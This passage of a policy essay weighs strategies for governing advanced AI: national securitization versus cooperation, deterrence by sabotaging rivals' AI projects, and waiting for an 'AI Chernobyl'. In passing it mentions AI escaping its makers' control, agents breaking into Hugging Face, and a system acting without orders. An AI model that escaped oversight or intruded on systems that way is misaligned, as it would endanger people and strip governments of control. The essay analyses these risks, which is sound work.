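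Futerman's most important objection is to the sequence of Aschenbrenner's plan, which was to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. Officials have to believe that the nation's survival depends on being ahead in order to get the money and powers to build the lead. They would then have to stop acting on that belief just when it seems most urgent. Futerman points out that the Manhattan Project continued after Germany had dropped out of the race, and that American officials believed in a missile gap that did not exist.

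He also suggested that AGI might be so expensive that only a government project could pay for it. AGI would then arrive later without such a project, and countries could forgo it without losing much. This argument has become less convincing, because Anthropic needed no government project to reach the acceleration METR measured.

### The objections and his replies

Futerman wrote that national securitization is dangerous "definitionally". A reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which states do too little to reduce a danger, so it is trivially true that such a failure leaves people in danger. Futerman admitted that he had worded this badly and said the disputable claim was that national securitization causes the failure. He also called the definition slippery, and said he could think of cases in which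 macrosecuritization fails but states still act effectively.

That concession weakens his argument more than the poor wording did. Baruch's plan failed, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some people credit luck, and others credit deterrence, which belongs to the national way of thinking Futerman distrusts. To test Sears's thesis fairly, researchers would have to record which account of a danger won and, separately, how much the danger then fell.

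The same reader thought AI was too unusual for historical comparisons and did not see why governments would unite against it. Futerman replied that the comparisons are limited but useful, and that Aschenbrenner relies on history too. He gave three reasons for thinking agreement was possible. Work on the Baruch Plan, from drafting to negotiation, took only a year. AI companies had publicly acknowledged that their products might cause extinction, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies had. A halt to AGI would also disrupt far fewer people's lives than rapid cuts in carbon emissions.

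In 2026 some of the companies' leaders asked for a slower pace, which supports his point about the companies. But Trump and Johnson turned them down, so winning over the companies was not enough to persuade the government.

The reader was also becoming more sympathetic to Aschenbrenner because he expected Trump to return to power, thought JD Vance saw AI safety as a left-wing cause, and hoped that national security officials could persuade Republicans when nobody else could. He asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a united response was likely. Futerman shared his pessimism about Trump but thought Aschenbrenner's strategy was among the worst remaining options, because it would also undermine ordinary rules such as safety tests. He added that Republicans cared about more than national security, so it wasn't obvious that safety advocates had to start there.

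Each of them was partly right. The June 2026 orders against Anthropic showed how quickly officials who cite national security can act, but they did nothing about the danger of losing control of AI. Another reader thought Aschenbrenner probably had the better strategy but agreed with Futerman that the essay had not shown it to be inevitable.

### Restraint for the nation's own sake

Even a government that cares only about its own survival has reason to fear losing control of AI. For Wæver, a state's survival means keeping the power to govern itself, and an AI that escaped its makers' control could take that power from Beijing as easily as from Washington. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that states share an interest in remaining the only bodies allowed to use force. AI that armed terrorists, or that nobody could direct, would threaten that monopoly in democracies and dictatorships alike.

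They think national security can therefore lead toward cooperation. Officials already know how to protect their own country, so they can act sooner than if they had to begin with a treaty. They can then save negotiations for the parts of the problem that no country can solve alone. For example, a government that makes AI companies block help with biological weapons also protects people abroad. Even a measure aimed at China can do this, because if American companies protect their models so well that Chinese spies cannot copy them, criminals will find it harder too.

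Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that what a government fears matters more than whom it wants to protect. If it mainly fears that AI will escape control or help someone build a weapon, its precautions will tend to protect other countries. A government that mainly fears China will win has reasons to put AI into weapons, spend more and take less care, and it might even attack a rival's data centers.

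*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) gives national security reasons for caution that don't involve superintelligence. Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, worries that officers will expect too much of AI, miscalculate, and stumble into long wars that AI fails to win. He also fears that they will lose the habit of thinking for themselves. He compares talk of AGI to debates on cybersecurity, in which people exaggerated the danger of catastrophic cyberwar and paid less attention to everyday espionage.

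Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, arguing that computers do not care about anything and so cannot take over human judgment. This has little bearing on whether AI can speed up research, because a system can find a better training method without caring about it. But nothing measured in 2026 undermines his warning about war, where commanders still have to decide what is worth fighting for.

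### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Schmidt, as chair of the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang, with his newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War", had done much to promote the race, but here they and Hendrycks argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

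The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance or lose control of a superintelligence. It would sabotage the rival's project first, starting with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bombing the data centers. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from rushing ahead. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The argument doesn't depend on trust between governments or concern for humanity, so it might appeal to officials who would dismiss scientists' statements about the dangers of AI.

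Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over its computers, and they think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI program. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for the company's acceleration. A Chinese intelligence service would have to judge from outside unless it had spies or stolen files.

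A made-up example shows how acceleration affects Beijing's threat to attack the American project. Suppose Beijing considers American domination as bad as a nuclear war, thinks the project has a 20 percent chance of bringing domination, and thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. Attacking would then reduce the risk of domination by 10 percentage points, so it makes sense only if the chance of starting a nuclear war is below 10 percent. If clear signs of an intelligence explosion raise the estimated chance of domination from 20 to 60 percent, Beijing would accept a nuclear risk of up to 30 percent. The threat becomes more believable, which helps deterrence, but a mistaken estimate also becomes much more dangerous.

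American leaders would also have to accept being vulnerable to sabotage. Because their laboratories are ahead, deterrence by sabotage would restrain the United States more than China for now. Washington accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when it agreed with Moscow to limit missile defenses so that neither side could escape retaliation. But by then the Soviet Union had about as many long-range missiles as the United States, and a country that believes it is winning has less reason to accept such a bargain.

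### Waiting for a disaster

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and wrote a 2024 report on catastrophic AI risk for the American government. They expect leaders to act only after people have died. On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, they described an "AI Chernobyl". In one version, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. They expect Trump to negotiate directly with Xi after such an event. Trump would need to be sure that China had stopped, and Jeremie Harris said the technology to verify this does not exist yet.

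He considers a treaty a "non-starter" before then because it would need two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, more than either party holds. Presidents can make weaker agreements without the Senate, as Trump did with Xi twice in the autumn of 2026, but the next president can drop them.

So far events fit the brothers' view. Agents broke into Hugging Face and killed nobody, and neither government ordered a halt. History gives mixed evidence on whether a disaster would change this. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was a clear warning, but the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the weapon it had demonstrated, and the plan to control atomic energy failed the next year. The Cuban missile crisis killed very few people, but it left both governments afraid of the same war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests.

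An AI disaster could lead to restraint or to a faster race. If investigators showed that a system had acted without orders, both governments would have the same thing to fear. If investigators could not tell whether China had sent it, Americans might demand revenge and a faster program. The brothers are therefore right that someone has to prepare, though the most useful preparation may be developing ways to quickly establish what happened.

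Jeremie Harris also said that in 2020 people at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, told the brothers not to brief the government. They feared officials would hear that AGI was powerful, ignore the danger and start a Manhattan Project. The brothers briefed officials anyway and found that they reacted sensibly. The officials doubted that progress would continue but agreed that it would be worrying if it did. Four years later a congressional commission did propose such a project, but Congress ignored it. The funder's fear was therefore reasonable, but the brothers' silence would not have kept the idea from others.

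### Precautions, and who speaks for humanity

Riskification offers a way to restrain AI that needs neither an enemy nor a disaster. The ozone treaty worked in much the same way. Governments agreed on a schedule of cuts and later tightened it, without suspending the normal rules of politics.

Dramatic claims about survival may still help to bring such precautions about. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) found that people often used images of apocalypse in climate politics, but exceptional measures rarely followed. Governments mostly responded with routine risk management, which the images helped to justify. The Center for American Progress similarly followed its warning about automated AI research with a call for a joint committee. This pattern will encourage anyone who expects routine management to be enough, but people who fear an intelligence explosion within a year or two will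 see it as the same failure that Sears described.

Risk management can also expand government power. Corry reports that some scholars see risk as the new security. Governments can justify permanent exceptional measures by pointing to dangers that are only possible, since such dangers never end. Corry started from this problem when he developed his idea of riskification, which keeps precautions separate from emergency powers.

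In a later article, Hobson and Corry applied a similar concern to Sears's proposal that security policy should put humanity first. Someone has to decide who counts as humanity and what it needs, and they worry that powerful countries will present their own interests as everyone's. States have already justified wars and interventions as protecting human life. Hobson and Corry's most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the world might need constant surveillance to stop individuals from building devastating weapons. An American order to halt every large training run on Earth, enforced by bombing, would raise the same concern, even if the danger were real.

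In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan of University College Cork objects to talk of extinction. He argues that warnings about superintelligence make AI executives look like reluctant guardians whom nobody else can replace. If extinction is at stake, he writes, public debate starts to look like a luxury. Meanwhile, software already sets the pace for Amazon warehouse workers, and people in poorer countries suffer trauma from sorting violent images to train AI systems. In his view, the political energy these people need goes to rules for the largest future models.

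O'Sullivan gives little evidence that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. President Biden's 2023 order and the European Union's AI Act both cover present harms as well as the largest models, although O'Sullivan thinks the firmest obligations in Biden's order applied to the largest models. He also calls the idea of machines improving their own design a mathematical extrapolation. That is harder to defend now that METR has measured a speed-up. But he is right that executives who warn of catastrophe often ask to stay in charge of preventing it.

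O'Sullivan's proposals include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction want the same things. He would have citizens and legislatures decide on these measures, which takes time and requires facts that companies now keep private. Reliable ways to check what a laboratory is doing would help citizens and legislatures decide, inspectors enforce ordinary rules, and two presidents end a crisis.
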